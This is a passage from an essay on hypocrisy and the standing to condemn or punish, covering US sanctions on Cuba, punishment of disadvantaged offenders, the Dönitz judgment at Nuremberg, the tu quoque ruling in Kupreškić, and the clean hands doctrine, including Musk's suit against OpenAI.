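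Nili tests the two leading accounts of hypocrisy against these puzzles. Matt King holds that hypocrites attend to the wrong faults. If so, a flawed democracy has a reason to hold back, because it should repair itself first. James Goldgeier and Bruce Jentleson made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* after the Capitol attack, urging Joe Biden to replace his planned international democracy summit with a domestic one. Nili objects that a government can address faults at home and abroad at the same time, and that misdirected attention cannot explain why the charge of hypocrisy seems both relevant and irrelevant.

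The equality account holds that hypocrites treat others as less than equals. It might explain why sanctions would be worse than words, since punishing someone for a fault you share seems a graver insult than scolding him for it. Nili objects that judging a person does not require claiming to be superior to him. When Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, went on trial in 2020, the judges refused to let him miss the opening session, and a commentator remarked that he would have to rise for them like a common man. The judges were denying that he was above the law, not claiming to be better than him. Nili adds that if unequal treatment were the only thing wrong with hypocrisy, a hypocrite should be able to fix it by admitting his faults.

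I don't think either objection is decisive.

Netanyahu was a citizen of the state whose judges tried him, but nobody has appointed the United States to judge Cuba. Blinken's confession did the United States very little harm, and a confession does not restore equality if only one side faces consequences.

Nili's own view is that hypocrites pretend to have better motives than they do. Admitting past faults does not dispel suspicion about present motives, so it is no surprise that Blinken's critics were unmoved.

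He traces the ambivalence to the seriousness of the subject. Before the 2020 election, Fox News hosts asked the Democratic politician Pete Buttigieg about differences between Biden and his running mate, Kamala Harris, on health care. Buttigieg dodged the question by asking why an evangelical Christian like Mike Pence wanted to run with Donald Trump. Health care is too important to dodge, but also too important to discuss with people who are only pretending to care about it, as the hosts were if they just wanted to score points. The same answer would have been insulting to voters who asked at a town hall meeting.

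Sanctions produce the same mixed reaction. An autocrat who hunts down dissidents has done too much wrong to be entitled to complain about his critics. But broad sanctions can ruin innocent people's lives, so it is fair to ask whether the government imposing them cares enough about those people to be trusted with sanctions. Nili thinks we should listen more readily when the regime's victims ask this than when the regime does.

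### A visa ban and an oil blockade

The inaction puzzle is the hardest for Nili, because a bad motive does not usually cancel a good reason to act. He imagines a self-absorbed man who finds his neighbour's teenage son alone and in danger, and takes him home only to impress a woman. The man should still take the boy home. Nili calls this a motive-independent action, because it takes little time and requires no special skill or perseverance.

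Suppose the neighbour has to spend two years abroad and needs a guardian for her son. The same man volunteers, hoping to win her goodwill for a financial scheme, although he knows he would neglect the boy and that better volunteers are available. It would be wrong for him to take the role. Raising a troubled teenager is a motive-dependent action because it takes sustained attention, which someone with the wrong motives is very unlikely to give.

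Cancelling the visas of a corrupt elite is like taking the boy home. A government might do it merely to appease a powerful third country and still be doing the right thing. How it treats its own minorities makes little difference, because cancelling a visa does not require it to look after anyone.

A broad embargo is more like the guardianship. A government that is indifferent to the people living under an autocracy is less likely to find out which goods they depend on, look for less harmful alternatives, check how the most vulnerable are faring, or adjust the sanctions when circumstances change. Nili argues that if this neglect is predictable, the government should not impose the embargo.

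The American measures against Cuba include both kinds. Freezing a police chief's assets is almost as simple as a visa ban, but someone has to correct mistakes and decide when to take people off the list. The State Department also warned foreign banks that they could face penalties for dealing with anyone on the list. If the warning made banks wary of Cuban business in general, someone would need to notice and respond.

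The oil measures require continuing care. In June the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the American measures were affecting Cubans' access to water, food and healthcare. A White House official replied that the sanctions target the leaders and entities that sustain the regime, as Ward (2026) reported in *White House defends Cuba sanctions as UN warns of harm*. That fairly describes the list published in May, but not a nationwide fuel shortage.

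Some evidence suggests that Washington adjusted its policy. Verfassungsblog (2026) cites reports from 30 March, two months into what it calls an effective oil blockade, that the United States would let a Russian tanker deliver 730,000 barrels of crude. The decision may have reflected concern for Cubans, or a wish to avoid a confrontation with Russia. By November, blackouts had become more common and Washington was extending its sanctions to new sectors. Even if the administration argued that pressure on Cuba's leaders is the quickest way to end the suffering, it would still have to show that it was tracking that suffering and trying to limit it.

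None of this evidence concerns African Americans, so it is hard to use Nili's argument to support Fabre's. Nili thinks a bad record at home makes it natural to suspect a country's motives abroad, and that polarised democracies may lack the competence and steadiness for long campaigns, since the next government may abandon them. But a domestic record is only indirect evidence. A country that treats its minorities badly could still run a careful sanctions programme, and an exemplary record at home doesn't show that a government cares who goes hungry abroad. Once an embargo has been in force for months, its effects and the government's response to them are much better evidence. Nili partly concedes this when he accepts that sanctions are not very different from other complex policies when it comes to hypocrisy.

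He is also pessimistic about what democracies can do to win trust. Their critics accuse them of empty rhetoric if they keep trading with kleptocrats, and predict disaster if they stop. Democracies may have more options than he allows. An embargo with fixed exemptions for fuel and medicine, and an expiry date that only an outside monitor could extend, would depend less on the motives of the government imposing it.

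### Punishing people the state has wronged

The problem is more acute in a state's own courts, because the state may have wronged the person it is punishing. Yost (2022), in *Standing to Punish the Disadvantaged*, describes a 14-year-old girl in Florida who escaped from a group home, broke into a house and repeatedly fired a shotgun at the deputies trying to catch her. She was charged with attempted murder. In two years as a ward of the state, she had lived in five group homes, a foster home and four mental hospitals, and had received one month of residential therapy. Florida spends less per person on mental health than any other state. Yost thinks it is reasonable to feel that Florida would be wrong to punish her as severely as a girl who had received good care.

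The legal philosophers Antony Duff and Victor Tadros question the state's standing to condemn her, rather than arguing that she was less responsible for what she did.

Tadros claims that poverty makes people more likely to commit crimes. A state that knows this and tolerates unjust poverty exposes its citizens to crimes it could have prevented. Tadros calls such a state hypocritical because it condemns offenders for being indifferent to victims' rights when it is indifferent to them itself. He also thinks the state is complicit in the crimes it has knowingly made more likely, so it is in effect a co-defendant and cannot sit as judge.

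Duff argues that in a criminal trial, the political community calls a person to answer for violating its values. A community that persistently and unrepentantly denies some of its members equal concern and respect lacks the standing to call them to answer for failing to show concern and respect to others. He applies this even to the gravest crimes. But a state that makes itself answerable for how it has treated these people recovers much of its standing.

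Neither Duff nor Tadros concludes that the state should let such offenders go, because both believe this would wrong the victims, some of whom the state has already treated unjustly. Tadros would exempt disadvantaged offenders whose crimes have no victims. Duff would exempt those who have broken rules against conduct that is not wrong in itself. He also wants the state to admit publicly that its justification for punishing the rest is compromised.

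Kyle Fritz, in *Hypocrisy, Inconsistency, and the Moral Standing of the State* (2019), doubts that such a state is a hypocrite, since it does not commit burglaries and then excuse itself. But it tends to punish deprived offenders more often or more harshly than others for the same crimes. Fritz argues that making an unfair exception of other people undermines the state's standing for the same reasons that making one of itself would. He accepts that the state then lacks standing against everyone who commits those crimes, including the rich.

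This is hard to believe for the same reason it was hard to believe that Olivia loses the right to blame any liar by excusing Paige. Fritz has still identified a real injustice, and courts could begin to correct it by giving similar sentences for similar crimes, whatever they think about standing.

### The mining executive's defence

Yost's main objection is that these arguments also protect privileged offenders. If the state has violated a general norm, such as showing concern for others, then rich criminals have violated it too, and a hypocritical state cannot condemn them either. If the norm is more specific, such as the ban on theft, the argument may no longer protect rich offenders, but then the state has not violated the norm. A libertarian might even say that a state with low taxes and widespread poverty respects property especially well. Yost thinks Duff's and Tadros's arguments are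 plausible only because they switch between the general norm and the specific one.

Tadros hopes that the state's complicity will distinguish poor offenders from rich ones, since unjust poverty encourages the crimes of the poor. Yost replies that states also encourage the crimes of the rich. Under American federal law, an employer whose most serious safety violations kill a worker commits a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of six months. After an explosion killed 29 miners, Don Blankenship, the head of the coal company Massey Energy, served a year for breaking mine safety laws. Leo Andrade received consecutive sentences of 25 years to life for stealing videotapes worth about $150. If lax laws make the state complicit in offences like Blankenship's, then the theory meant to explain our unease about punishing the poor also implies that the state has no standing to condemn him.

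Benjamin Ewing suggested in 2017 that accomplices lose standing only towards people they have wronged. Florida wronged the girl by failing to treat her, but nobody wronged Blankenship by regulating his mines too lightly. Yost answers that an accomplice to murder is equally complicit whether he is friendly to the killer or belittles him. This is true, but Ewing is asking which offenders have a complaint about being blamed, and a man who profited from the state's indulgence has very little to complain about. Ray points out that if standing comes in degrees, an unjust state could have somewhat reduced standing against everyone and much less against people in whose crimes it is complicit.

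Yost's other objection is more troublesome. If punishment is justified partly by the condemnation it expresses, a state without the standing to condemn lacks part of the justification for punishing, and so should not punish. He does not think concern for victims can supply the missing justification, because the state could show that concern through compensation, counselling or home security systems. Deterrence might supply it, but if deterrence justifies punishment, the state's standing hardly matters.

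Fritz combines several justifications and concludes that security, justice for victims and good consequences often outweigh a lack of standing. Yost fears that this would permit almost any punishment, since some justification will usually be available. That is a reasonable worry about prisons, but each justification can also limit the punishment it supports. For example, a state that detains someone only because she is dangerous has to release her when she no longer is.

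### Confession, and acting in the people's name

Ewing returned to the subject in *Do Unjust States Have the Standing to Blame?* (2023), which argues that unjust states should continue to condemn crime while also condemning their own wrongdoing. He holds that the law cannot adequately recognise and protect victims' basic rights without authoritative public condemnation. This partly answers Yost, since the state could compensate the deputies without declaring that it was wrong to shoot at them. Ewing also thinks that people who doubt the state's standing are often really objecting to what it says, because it blames the offender and leaves out its own part. The state can correct that by acknowledging its complicity. He adds that offenders may benefit from engaging with the criticism even if the state's standing is compromised.

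Such admissions could achieve more in a criminal case than Blinken's experience might suggest, because a state can do more for an offender than a diplomat usually does for a foreign critic. A judge could find that Florida had failed the girl, and the state could then provide the treatment it had withheld. That would come closer to what Duff means when he asks the state to make itself answerable.

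Ray replies that courts hold offenders to account in the people's name, so the state's hypocrisy and complicity do not settle whether courts may do so. An offender might object that the people are guilty too. Ray imagines a version of the party case in which every member of the community has held wild parties and encouraged this one. The host might then fairly say that he doesn't have to answer to them.

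Ray doubts that a real citizenry is like this. Citizens have no way to make decisions as a body apart from the state, so it is hard to say that they have done wrong together or share a duty not to punish. Individually, some promote unjust policies, some oppose or suffer under them, and Ray assumes that most do nothing.

Jane is one of these bystanders, and has no good excuse for her inaction. She sees Sally, who is poor and marginalised, brutally attack someone and run off with the victim's purse. Jane later hears Sally bragging about the attack and tells her she should be ashamed. "Look who's talking!" would be a very odd reply from Sally, though it might be apt if she had only shoplifted. Ray concludes that the people's failings might undermine an unjust state's standing over minor offences, but not over assault or murder.

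The argument depends on Jane being typical, and Ray admits it would fail if most citizens actively supported the injustice. Ray also accepts that a state may exceed its mandate if it treats offenders unjustly while trying and punishing them. This is a large concession if Fritz is right, because giving poor people harsher sentences for the same crimes is that kind of injustice.

The argument that an enforcer acts in the people's name does little to justify US sanctions on Cuba. Cuban officials do not answer to the American people as a burglar in Florida answers to his fellow citizens. The United States could hardly claim to speak for the world either. A week before the November sanctions, the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo for the 34th year, although Amiri reports that US lobbying led some countries to vote against the resolution or sit out the vote for the first time.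 The United States might claim to act for Cubans who have suffered repression, but then it would need to know what they think of the power cuts. The UN can more plausibly claim to act in a common name when it adopts sanctions itself, as it has on Iran.

### What a penalty adds to the complaint

A lack of standing to condemn defeats a penalty only to the extent that the penalty is justified as condemnation. Duus-Otterström and Kelly argue that protecting victims can be a separate justification. Florida may keep a dangerous girl away from shotguns without claiming any right to condemn her. The United States may freeze a police chief's account if this makes it harder for him to pay for repression. But a penalty justified this way has to actually protect people, and it is difficult to see how a blackout does that.

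An enforcer's record matters again when the penalty gives it long-term discretion over other people's lives. The objection is then that the enforcer may not be trustworthy, and it applies to a sincere but careless government as much as to a hypocritical one.

O'Brien and Whelan would prefer critics to make objections like this directly, without using the word "hypocrite". They object that the accusation lets people dismiss a speaker without considering what he says. They add that it rarely persuades political opponents, because people find hypocrisy in their enemies far more readily than in their friends. It can also discourage people from speaking, since silence is the easiest way to escape the charge. Many democracies are hypocritical about human rights, but O'Brien and Whelan think it would be considerably worse if they stopped professing those rights and urging other countries to respect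 them.

They are more hopeful than Nili about candour, at least where it doesn't force people to reveal private matters such as an abortion. They cite a psychological study by Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017), which found that people do not think badly of "honest hypocrites" who admit their inconsistency. Nili's doubts about Blinken suggest otherwise, perhaps because people are less willing to take a government at its word.

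Türk's criticism of the Cuba sanctions is the kind O'Brien and Whelan recommend. He objected that measures against entire sectors of an economy do broad and indiscriminate harm to the population, which would be just as good an objection if the country imposing them had a spotless record. But O'Brien and Whelan's case against accusing others of hypocrisy is mainly about debate, where dismissing a hypocrite may mean dismissing a sound argument. Refusing to trust a government with control over another country's fuel supply doesn't carry that risk.

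## Dönitz at Nuremberg: a charge the Allies shared

In November 1936 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a protocol in London on how submarines must treat merchant ships. Germany joined soon afterwards. By the end of 1941 the German, British and American navies had all given orders to sink ships on sight, and after the war the Allies put the German commanders on trial for it.

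The protocol repeated an article from a naval treaty of 1930. The article, reproduced by the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, forbids a warship to sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather allows it and land or another vessel is close by, according to *Submarine and Place of Safety*.

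This is hard for a submarine, which has no room for a freighter's crew and is easy to sink on the surface. The governments had recognized this in 1922, when they signed a treaty in Washington that required a submarine to leave a merchant ship alone if it could not follow the rules. The treaty never took effect. Its first article, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, describes the rules as protecting "the lives of neutrals and non-combatants at sea in time of war".

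### What Dönitz ordered

Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines, the U-boats, from 1936 and its whole navy from January 1943. At Nuremberg he faced the International Military Tribunal, whose judges came from Britain, the United States, France and the Soviet Union. The prosecutors accused him of unrestricted submarine warfare against all merchant ships, enemy or neutral, from the first day of the war. The Allied side was also the first to speak of hypocrisy, as the prosecutors said Germany had tried to disguise this warfare with "hypocritical references to international law and supposed violations by the Allies", in the words of the judgment on the history site PHDN.

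Germany broadened its orders to U-boats in stages. In September 1939 the navy told them to attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel. In October Dönitz ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, because he expected the ships to resist. On 1 January 1940 the U-boat command added all Greek merchant ships in a zone around the British Isles, although Greece was neutral. Later that month U-boats were allowed to sink almost any ship near the enemy coast, wherever Germany could pretend that a mine had sunk it.

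Britain had meanwhile given its merchant ships a military role. It armed them, sent many out under escort, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October 1939 that they had orders to ram U-boats if they could.

### The questions for Admiral Nimitz

Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, wanted written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet during the war. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* recounts that the head of the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

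The obvious way to use this was as a tu quoque ("you did it too") defence. According to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, when Kranzbühler made his request on 5 March 1946, the British prosecutor Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe objected that the American record was irrelevant because the tribunal had to decide whether Germany had broken the law. He added that the Americans might in any case have been retaliating.

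Kranzbühler replied that he believed the Americans had kept strictly within the law. He argued that they had signed the same rules as Germany, faced the same problems against Japan that Germany faced against Britain, and understood the rules in the same way. On his reading, the rules did not cover merchant ships with orders to resist, or ships that entered a war zone after a general warning. If the US Navy had read them the same way, that was evidence that Dönitz had acted legally.

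The argument was awkward for the prosecution. The Allied prosecutors were unlikely to call Nimitz a criminal, but if he had acted lawfully, it was hard to see why the same methods were a crime when Dönitz used them.

Maxwell-Fyfe responded that by the time the United States entered the war, Germany had already started attacking merchant ships without warning and Britain had armed its ships in response. Kranzbühler objected that German forces had not operated in the Pacific, so events in the Atlantic could not explain American conduct there. His objection seems right, since nothing Germany did to British ships could change what the United States owed to Japanese sailors.

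The American judge Francis Biddle was sceptical for a different reason. He asked how the conduct of any navy could show what a law means, since that was for the judges to decide. Kranzbühler replied that governments make international law by their acts as well as by treaties, and that Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, had told President Truman much the same.

The tribunal allowed the questions, and Kranzbühler offered Nimitz's answers in evidence on 2 July, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. He also said that American submarines did not generally rescue enemy survivors if doing so put the submarine in unusual danger or kept it from its mission.

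The answer about rescue mattered because of the *Laconia*, a British troopship that was carrying some 1,500 Italian prisoners when a U-boat torpedoed it in September 1942. Dönitz sent several U-boats to help. In Kranzbühler's account, preserved by the Harvard Law School Library, an Allied bomber attacked one of them while it was towing lifeboats and displaying a Red Cross flag. Dönitz let the rescue finish and then forbade his crews to attempt any more. The prosecution read the ban as a veiled order to kill survivors. Kranzbühler said the reason for it was the danger from aircraft, because a U-boat needed at least a minute to dive and might not see a plane in time. He conceded that some Allied seamen may have died because of the order, though he thought it had perhaps saved others.

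### Guilty, but not sentenced for it

The tribunal declined to hold Dönitz guilty for his warfare against armed British merchant ships. It found that he had broken the protocol by ordering U-boats to sink neutral ships without warning inside Germany's declared zones and by forbidding rescue. It thought the evidence too uncertain to conclude that he had ordered the killing of survivors, though it said that the ambiguous orders deserved "the strongest censure".

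The judges were not swayed by the argument that aircraft had made rescue impossible. They held that a commander who cannot rescue the crew must let the ship pass instead of sinking it. A British military court took a different approach when it tried Karl-Heinz Moehle, who had passed the *Laconia* order on to U-boat commanders. The report of *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946) treats an order not to rescue as lawful if the reason was danger to the submarine.

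The judges then decided, "in view of all of the facts proved" (PHDN), not to base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare. They mentioned in particular Nimitz's answer about the Pacific and a British Admiralty order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

Dönitz still went to prison for ten years. According to TracesOfWar, the tribunal convicted him of waging aggressive war and of war crimes but acquitted him of conspiracy. He had left in force Hitler's order to kill captured commandos, and had spoken of using 12,000 concentration camp prisoners in the shipyards. The tribunal made the same finding on submarine warfare against Admiral Erich Raeder, Dönitz's predecessor as head of the navy, according to TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*.

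### Why no penalty?

The judges named no principle, and there are at least three ways to explain what they did.

The judgment gives little support to the idea that the Allies lacked the standing to punish Dönitz for something they had done themselves. A court that doubted its right to condemn him would not have found him guilty and added a censure. The tribunal, which included Soviet judges, also convicted and sentenced him for waging aggressive war, although the Soviet Union had itself invaded Poland and Finland in 1939. If the judges had been worried about standing, that conviction should have worried them at least as much.

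The text is consistent with the view that the Allies kept the standing to condemn and lost only the standing to punish. On that view, though, Swiss judges with the same law and evidence should have sentenced Dönitz for the sinkings, and it is hard to believe they would have given Nimitz's answers no weight.

Kranzbühler's explanation would be that so many navies had sunk merchant ships on sight that the rule had changed. This comes closest to fitting the case of the armed British merchant ships. Even there, the judges pointed to what Britain had done with those ships, which had guns and orders to ram and so were no longer quite the kind of ship the protocol was written for. The judges said nothing about what Allied submarines had done to other countries' ships.

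For neutral ships, the judges rejected outright the idea that the rule had lapsed. Germany and Britain had both used operational zones in the First World War, and the governments that wrote the protocol made no exception for them despite knowing this. The judges also called Dönitz's acts "breaches" in the same sentence that spared him punishment for them, which would make no sense if the rule had lapsed.

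The practice was poor evidence of a new rule in any case. For practice to create a rule, lawyers normally expect states to believe that the law permits what they are doing. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* reports that the US Navy's lawyers recognised that unrestricted warfare violated the protocol and prepared justifications for it, including necessity and reprisal. Germany blamed mines for its sinkings. Kranzbühler admitted that this was meant to let Germany deny the sinkings to neutral governments, which would probably not have accepted its view of the law. Germany could hardly claim that other states had accepted a practice it hid from them. Governments did not abandon the old rule after the war, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists the protocol as still in force, with 53 parties.

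Equal treatment best explains the outcome. Dönitz had broken the rule, so the finding stood, but it would have been unfair to imprison him for conduct that went unpunished when British and American officers did the same. The Skagerrak order closely matched his own because it was an order to sink all vessels, including neutral ones. Unlike the argument from standing, the argument from equal treatment would apply whoever the judges were. It resembles Brook's complaint about paying a fine while Alder pays nothing.

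This is still an inference, and parts of it are uncertain. "All of the facts proved" could include ordinary mitigation, such as the danger from aircraft. The judges never decided whether the Allied orders were lawful reprisals, and if they were, the two sides had not done the same thing. The two sides also differed on rescue. Under the practice Nimitz described, the decision to attempt a rescue depended on the danger in each case, whereas Dönitz, as his own lawyer explained, worded his order to take that decision away from his commanders. If the judges had applied equal treatment strictly, they might still have given him some penalty for that order.

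### The villages of the Lašva Valley

In 2000 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia heard a much blunter version of the "you did it too" argument in *Kupreškić*, a case about attacks by Bosnian Croats on Muslim civilians in the Lašva Valley in central Bosnia. The defence suggested that these attacks were somehow justifiable because Muslims were attacking Croats in the same way.

The judges replied, in the extract published by the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, that tu quoque "has no place in contemporary international humanitarian law". Put simply, their reasoning was as follows:

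1. The defence assumes that the duties are reciprocal, so that one side's breach releases the other.
2. But the central duties of humanitarian law are absolute, and a state cannot suspend them.
3. So a fighter has to respect them whatever the enemy does.

The ICTY's own summary of the case lists five convictions, with sentences from six to 25 years, and one acquittal. An appeal later cleared the three Kupreškićs because the evidence against them was too weak, but left the tu quoque ruling unchanged. Later judges have repeated that ruling. In 2009 they applied it to Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who had described bombing as a legal response to enemy attacks, according to the IRMCT's *Tu quoque*.

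The courts in *Kupreškić* and the Dönitz case answered different questions, so *Kupreškić* did not overrule the Dönitz judgment. The defendants in Bosnia argued that the enemy's crimes made their own acts permissible. The Nuremberg tribunal never accepted that about Dönitz and still held that he had broken the law. The Yugoslavia tribunal also had less reason to worry about equal treatment, because it belonged to neither side and tried officers of the Bosnian army as well. *Kupreškić* therefore offers little guidance on sentencing when the prosecutors' own side has committed the same offence and nobody will ever try it.

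### A promise to a rival and a duty to a sailor

The reasoning in *Kupreškić* depends on whom a rule protects. The naval treaty of 1930 contains both rules that protect governments and rules that protect individuals. Most of it limited the size of the signatories' fleets. Such a limit is a bargain between governments, so if Japan built more ships than it had promised, the United States would lose the benefit of the bargain and could fairly say that it was no longer bound. States often make this argument about treaties, as in the dispute over sanctions on Iran.

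The article on submarines also appeared in a treaty between governments, but it protected passengers and sailors, who had not signed the treaty and could not make any navy comply. The signatories seem to have noticed the difference, because they let the limits on their fleets expire at the end of 1936 but kept the submarine article in force indefinitely.

This is a problem for Maxwell-Fyfe as well as for Dönitz. He suggested that the Americans might have been retaliating, which treats the rule as a promise to Japan that Japan could forfeit. He may have been right about the law, since the law of the 1940s allowed reprisals more broadly than *Kupreškić* does. But it is hard to see how Japanese merchant sailors, who had not bombed Pearl Harbor, could have lost their claim to a warning because of what their government did.

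A merchant ship can lose its protection through its own conduct, which explains the tribunal's treatment of the armed British ships quite well. The protocol already made an exception for ships that resist. Losing protection was hard on the crews, who had not chosen to carry guns, but the U-boat commander was responding to a danger from the ship in front of him, not to a breach elsewhere.

Greece was neutral when the U-boat command ordered attacks on Greek ships in January 1940, four months before the British order for the Skagerrak. Nothing Britain or the United States did later could have weakened Greek sailors' claim not to be attacked. Treating German and Allied admirals equally did not help these sailors, because it meant that nobody went to prison for sinking neutral ships. Their families did at least get a public finding that the orders were illegal, which is worth something if Ewing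 is right that victims need authoritative condemnation. Trying the British and American officers too would have served them better, but no court could have done so without the consent of the victorious governments.

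## Unclean hands in court: Musk v. OpenAI and antitrust suits

Unlike the Nuremberg tribunal, a civil court usually has power over both sides, so it can address misconduct by either. American judges still sometimes reject a claim because of the claimant's own misconduct.

The clean hands rule comes from equity, the part of English and American law that grew out of the old Court of Chancery. Judges have always had some discretion over whether to grant equitable remedies, such as injunctions and orders to give up profits. They used it to refuse these remedies to people who had behaved badly, on the maxim that whoever comes into equity must come with clean hands.

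### A witness paid to keep quiet

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Keystone Driller Co. v. General Excavator Co.* (1933) sets out both the rule and its main limit. Keystone owned five patents on parts of a ditching machine. Its general manager, Downie, knew that Bernard Clutter might have used one of the devices before Downie applied for its patent, which could have made that patent invalid. Downie paid Clutter to sign a statement calling his version an abandoned experiment and to keep the details secret.

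Keystone then won a patent case against one manufacturer. Nine days later it sued two more, and relied on that victory when it asked for immediate injunctions. The court refused the injunctions but made the manufacturers post bonds. Late in 1930 their lawyers questioned Clutter a second time and uncovered the bargain.

The trial judge thought Downie's conduct highly reprehensible but let the suits go ahead because Keystone had not hidden any evidence in these cases. The Supreme Court held that all of Keystone's claims failed, because Keystone had used a judgment it won by suppressing evidence and the patents covered parts of the same machine.

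The maxim applies only if the misconduct has an "immediate and necessary relation" to the relief the claimant wants. Courts of equity "do not make the quality of suitors the test" and do not use the maxim to punish unrelated wrongs. If Downie's only misconduct had been cheating on his taxes, Keystone could still have sued.

The rule therefore has less to do with hypocrisy than its name suggests. Nobody accused Keystone of holding other companies to a standard of honesty that it failed to meet. The judges worried that helping Keystone would mean helping a fraud. This is closer to the complaint about complicity, except that here the court itself would be the accomplice.

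A claimant with unclean hands can lose even to someone who behaved worse. In another patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1945 that the maxim applies "however improper may have been the behavior of the defendant". The trial court in *Hall v. Wright* (OpenJurist) found two business rivals both guilty of unfair competition and refused to help either. That ruling treated the rivals equally but did nothing for customers, whom unfair competition often misleads. The rule now matters more because, according to Anenson's *Announcing the "Clean Hands" Doctrine*, some courts apply it to claims outside equity and under statutes.

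### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He later added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a defendant.

Musk claimed that he had given OpenAI the money specifically to develop artificial intelligence safely and as open source, for the benefit of humanity and not to enrich anyone, as Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) explains. His evidence included messages from 2015, in which Altman asked for $30 million over five years and Musk replied that they had to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman told him that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit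 Restructuring* (2026).

Musk said OpenAI broke these commitments by moving its staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company, in which Microsoft invested $13 billion and Brockman acquired a stake worth $30 billion. His lawyers also accused OpenAI's leaders of failing to open-source their technology or put safety first, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports.

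OpenAI answered that Musk's gifts were general support. This mattered because the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that only a gift for a specific purpose creates a charitable trust. Her example was a gift to a hospital for research on one disease, rather than for the hospital's general use. A year earlier she had called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

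OpenAI also argued that its charity was now one of the richest in the world, with a stake worth about $200 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind. The comparison is a little unfair, since by OpenAI's account most of the money came only because of the conduct Musk was suing over.

### The defence the jury never reached

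OpenAI argued that Musk had unclean hands because he had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival AI business. The judge struck out this defence in July 2025, along with 15 others, including one that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) quotes her as finding the defences insufficiently alleged, irrelevant, redundant or immaterial. The unclean-hands and lateness defences were both back in the case by the trial.

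The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of trust, and two for unjust enrichment, from when he knew or should have known he had a claim. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk said he had no reason to sue over the earlier Microsoft deals, and that only the 2023 deal showed him the trust had been broken.

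On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury decided that Musk had filed both claims too late. It answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), and under the instructions, it stopped there. The jurors did not decide whether there was a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Musk had unclean hands, and a donor with clean hands who had waited as long would also have lost.

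The jury was only advisory because the claims were mainly equitable, which meant the judge had to decide them. She dismissed them from the bench that day and adopted the verdict in a written order on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk plans to appeal. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on these claims, because without one he would normally have to wait to appeal until the court had dealt with the rest of his lawsuit. By mid-August the judge had not granted one, and Musk had not filed an appeal.

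The question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued too late, so the verdict was not a ruling on hypocrisy. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless told reporters that it confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He added that Musk had held his claims back to use as a weapon. Savitt may be right about Musk's motives, but the reason for the delay does not change whether the claims were late.

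With the jury out of the room, the judge called the trial ironic because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building xAI, a for-profit company in the same field. But she added that the trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, and she kept most of the argument about AI safety from the jury.

### Would it have worked?

Under *Keystone*, the hiring argument looks weak. Musk did not obtain his claim to a charitable trust by recruiting OpenAI's engineers, and the recruiting has no bearing on what he and Altman agreed in 2015. OpenAI could say that he was hiring away the charity's staff while claiming to protect the charity, but that connection is much looser than the one in *Keystone*, where the plaintiff relied on a tainted judgment.

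xAI makes Musk look inconsistent, but it is not obviously an unmet commitment. Someone can believe that OpenAI must remain a charity because it promised donors that it would, while running a company that made no such promise. Musk's position is harder to defend if he thinks that nobody should build advanced AI for profit. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that he did say it was important to remove the profit incentive, and that in 2025 he led a group of for-profit investors who tried to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97 billion.

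The most relevant accusation concerned the founders' 2017 arguments about how to fund the work. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, and trial evidence showed that the founders had discussed giving him control of a for-profit arm. If he had been willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI provided he ran it, that would affect what he could fairly complain about when the others set one up without him. This is Cohen's "you're involved in it yourself" objection, and it concerns the issue the parties were litigating. It would not settle the case, because agreeing to raise some money through a company is different from agreeing to everything OpenAI later did with it.

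### Price-fixers who may sue

American antitrust law bans price-fixing and other agreements that suppress competition. A business harmed by a breach can sue for three times its losses. The people best placed to sue have often taken part in similar conduct, so defendants have tried versions of the clean-hands argument. These have rarely succeeded.

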